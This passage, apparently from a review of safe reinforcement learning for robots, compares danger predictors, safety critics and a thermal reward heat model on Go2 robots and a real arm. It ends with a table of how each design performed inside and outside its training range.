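| Plugging in a USB connector (real arm) | 70% | 58% | 84% | 74% |

SEVI's predictor outputs a risk estimate and a measure of how much training evidence supports it. If the risk is high or there is little evidence, a recovery policy trained on human demonstrations takes over. This addresses the weakness of fear models that give confident scores for situations absent from their training data. On the real arm under changed conditions, however, SEVI flagged only 57% of the dangerous runs.

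In three-hour learning sessions on the real USB task, the arm averaged 56 unsafe events without protection, 35 with the older kind of critic and 15 with SEVI. Shithil and Liu had collected the recovery demonstrations for this same task, so the sessions tested learning on site more than a change of environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) reports a similar warning signal for a simulated Go2 that trained on flat ground and then walked on uneven ground with sensor noise and pushes. Several critics estimated the same quantity, and their estimates differed more in the unfamiliar conditions.

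### A heat model on a second robot

The heat model in Ségas and colleagues' thermal reward carried over much better than these danger predictors. They fitted it to runs that used only the manufacturer's controller and loads of 0 and 5 kilograms. The 21 other runs, about 39 hours in total, also covered a second Go2, learned gaits and loads up to 10 kilograms. They had used nine of these runs to choose the model's structure, and they scored the other twelve only once. The typical error stayed below 1.25 °C in every run.

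The difference probably comes from what each model has to represent. The heat model has 22 parameters and a fixed physical form, in which heat rises with the square of the torque whatever the load. The equation therefore still holds when doubling the load takes the robot outside the measured range. A network that predicts accidents from camera images has no such equation that still holds when the scene changes. The heat model is also limited, because all the recordings were made indoors, away from wind and direct sun.

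The policy carried over to the real robot less exactly than the heat model did. When the robot carried 5 kilograms, its motor loads implied a final temperature 4.6 °C higher than in simulation, compared with a difference of 0.8 °C without a load. Checking the model and the policy separately helped avoid wrongly blaming the heat model for this gap.

### What each design has been tested on

In this table, "inside" means the test conditions were new samples from the training range, and "outside" means they went beyond that range.

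| Design | What changed | Inside or outside the training range | Simulation or hardware | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable-volume reward (Daubt and Redder) | Width and position of the obstacle | Inside | Simulation | Policy carried over, with 99 successes in 100 against 82; no plain penalty to compare with |
| Reward chosen by search (Singh and colleagues) | Positions of boxes and worms | Inside | Simulation | Reward taught new agents well; no measure of damage |
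| Learned reward (Zheng and colleagues) | Meaning and number of commands, learning algorithm | Outside | Simulation | Reward carried over; policies copied from other methods did badly |
| Surprise minimisation (Chen) | Game levels | Inside | Simulation | Helped in one game, made little difference in the other |
| Barrier reward with filter (CBF-RL, tested by Cinun and Hu) | Width of passages, shape of obstacles | Outside | Both | Safer than ordinary training in simulation, but success fell from 85% to 31%; no successes in one real layout |
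| Safety critic (Srinivasan and colleagues) | Walking speed, friction, size of turn | Outside, by a modest amount | Simulation | Fewer failures while learning, sometimes too cautious |
| Danger predictors (Shithil and Liu) | Appearance and arrangement of the scene | Outside | Both | Every predictor became less accurate |
| Thermal reward, heat model (Ségas and colleagues) | Second robot, other gaits, loads up to 10 kg | Outside | Hardware | Model carried over |
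| Thermal reward, policy (Ségas and colleagues) | Real robot instead of simulated, 5 kg load, stairs | Inside for load and stair height | Hardware | Policy carried over, with one run per condition; no tuned torque penalty on the real robot |
| Tool-life reward (Wu and colleagues) | Real arm instead of simulated, notches in the tools | Inside for tools and tasks, outside for the notches | Hardware | Policy carried over, and tools lasted 1.6 to more than 3 times as long |
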